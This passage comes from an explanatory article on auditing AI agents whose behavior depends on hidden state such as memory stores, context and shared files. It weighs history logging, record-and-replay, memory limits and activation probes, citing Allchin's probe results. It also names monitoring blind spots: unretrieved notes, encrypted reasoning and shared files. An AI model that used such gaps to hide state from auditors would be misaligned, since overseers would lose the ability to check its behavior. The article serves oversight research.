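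The language model's context is a harder problem. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that it acts as an extra memory. If the booking agent has 16 official states but also rereads the whole conversation, anything in that conversation can affect its decisions. To prevent this, the harness would have to build each prompt from only the official state and the latest message. Limiting the context's length makes the memory finite, but it can still have 10^5,000,000 possible states.

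Developers can also leave the agent other places to store information. A shop might delete the refund agent's memory store but still let it write comments on orders and read them later. Several agents with small memories can together have an unlimited one if they share files. A limit therefore has to cover every place the agents can write to and read from.

The paper does not measure how much these limits reduce performance, but the gains from Song and colleagues' memory store and from private notes in Hangman suggest that the reduction can be large. Clearing memory between sessions is a milder restriction. The agent can still use notes within a session, but they don't accumulate across sessions. Any changes the agent made to outside systems remain.

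### Reading state from the network itself

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity could try to read the hidden state directly. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this on small neural networks that had to control a hidden machine. Each network saw a sequence of symbols, each of which changed the machine's state, and chose about half of them itself. It earned a reward only if the machine finished in an acceptable state. Allchin trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the machine's current state from the network's activity.

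The probe failed on 86 of 103 permutation automata and on 20 of 50 other automata. Allchin counted a probe as failing if it achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The lock from the refund example is one, because a toggle always swaps open and locked. An agent that loses count of the toggles can't work out the lock's state from the latest few symbols.

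A more flexible classifier gave nearly the same result, so the probe's simplicity was probably not the main cause. The same type of network could represent the states when Allchin trained it on the correct answers. Training on the reward had apparently not led most of these networks to track the states.

That could help in an audit by showing that an agent is acting without knowing whether a record is locked. But a successful reading doesn't prove that the agent uses the information. In one task, Allchin altered the activity that represented the machine's state in five networks. The networks then chose the action that matched the altered state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% after random changes of the same size.

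These tasks are also much simpler than an agent's work. The synthetic machines had at most 11 states, and Allchin describes the tests on language models as preliminary. In those tests, the probe's score on counting tasks fell from 0.48–0.62 for sequences of eight symbols to 0.13–0.25 for sequences of 24. A score of 1 is a perfect reading, and 0 is no better than guessing the most common state.

Training a probe requires examples in which the true state is known. For the refund agent, an auditor could make these by planting "approved" and "refused" notes, but this would not work for a kind of note that nobody suspected. A probe also reads only the model's activity during the current call. Since a language model keeps nothing between calls, the probe can't detect a note in the memory store that has not yet entered the context.

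### Choosing between the remedies

The best choice depends mostly on where the missing state is and who can get access to it.

| Remedy | Access needed | Main cost | Privacy | Hidden state covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add history to the state | Traces that contain the relevant events | Expert choices, and more data as the state grows | Little new data if the events are already logged | Deadlines, consents and other known events; misses anything unlogged |
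| Record and replay | The harness, memory store and tools | Storage, engineering and repeated runs | Highest exposure, because records may contain full conversations | Notes, context and saved tool state; misses encrypted reasoning and unrecorded systems |
| Limit memory | Control over the agent's design | Lost capability | Can reduce how much the agent keeps | Every store the limit covers; misses the context unless the harness restricts it too |
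| Read activations | The model's internal activity and examples with known states | Training and checking a probe for each kind of state | Needs sensitive examples if the state concerns real customers | State the model represents during the current call; misses notes not yet retrieved |

Recording and limiting the agent's state can each be more useful when done together. Suppose the refund shop replaces free-text notes with three yes-or-no fields for each customer, which the agent can change only between sessions. The harness logs the fields when a conversation starts, and the analyst adds them to the model's state. Three fields have eight combinations, so with four labels the chain has at most 32 states and 96 free probabilities. An ordinary set of logs could be enough to estimate most of these probabilities if each combination appears often enough.

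This chain could learn that the agent treats customers differently depending on their fields, which the original four-label chain could not. But the agent could no longer record that a customer's last two kettles broke in the same courier's van. Its behavior could still depend on anything said earlier in the conversation, so the shop would have to test the new chain on whole conversations before relying on it.
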